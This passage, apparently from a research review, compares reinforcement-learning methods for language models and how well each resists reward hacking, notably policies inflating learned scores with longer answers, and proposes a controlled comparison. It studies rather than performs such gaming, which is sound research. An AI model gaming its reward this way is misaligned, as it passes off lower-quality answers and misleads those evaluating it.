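The G3PO and GRPO policies both raised the learned score by writing much longer answers, but G3PO's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 for GRPO. G3PO ranked answers by correctness first, so a longer wrong answer could not outrank a correct one. This protection depends on the correctness check, because a wrong answer that passes by mistake outranks every answer that fails.

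Neither method can protect a task that has no check. If all the responses in a group have the same checked result, the learned judge's scores alone determine their order. This would be true of every group of counselling replies, so G3PO would reduce to GOPO, which only ranks the learned scores. However, Pronesti and colleagues found that a G3PO policy trained on multiple-choice medical questions also did better on open-ended ones, meeting 48.1% of the weighted criteria compared with 45.4% for GRPO. Training on checkable tasks may therefore help with related tasks that have no check, but it doesn't protect a policy that trains directly on open-ended responses.

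### What would a fair comparison with GPRL look like?

The published gains of these methods can't show which of them works best, because the experiments have too little in common:

| Method | Policy | Task | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRL | Llama 3, 8 billion | General chat | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
| Dynalize | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Counselling and stories | Grades from a model judge |
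| PAR | Four models, 2 to 9 billion | General chat | Win rate against the starting model |
| Behavioral Self-Rewarding | Qwen3, 14 and 32 billion | Fixing software | Share of problems solved |
| G3PO | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Medicine and mathematics | Mostly accuracy |

A gain of 0.43 on a six-point counselling scale can't be converted into points of win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. The baselines also failed to different degrees, and PAR's improvement looks very large partly because the policy without it had collapsed.

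A fair test would use the same starting policy, preference data, prompts, group size, response limit and number of updates for every method. Umer and colleagues already match most of these between GPRL and their GRPO baseline. But GPRL's controller can tighten the KL penalty during training, so the scalar run should be able to do the same, for example by following the KL coefficients recorded in the GPRL run. Each method should also be run several times and scored at regular intervals by people or judges that had no part in training.

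Dynalize has an advantage over GPRL because it uses a large language model to identify what is going wrong. Researchers could account for this by training four kinds of policy, using either a Bradley-Terry model or a GPM, each with and without the penalties. If the scalar form is the root cause of reward hacking, the GPM policies should hack the reward less than the Bradley-Terry policies, both with and without the penalties. If the penalties help equally with both models and the GPM adds little, the more important cause is probably what the preference model failed to learn.
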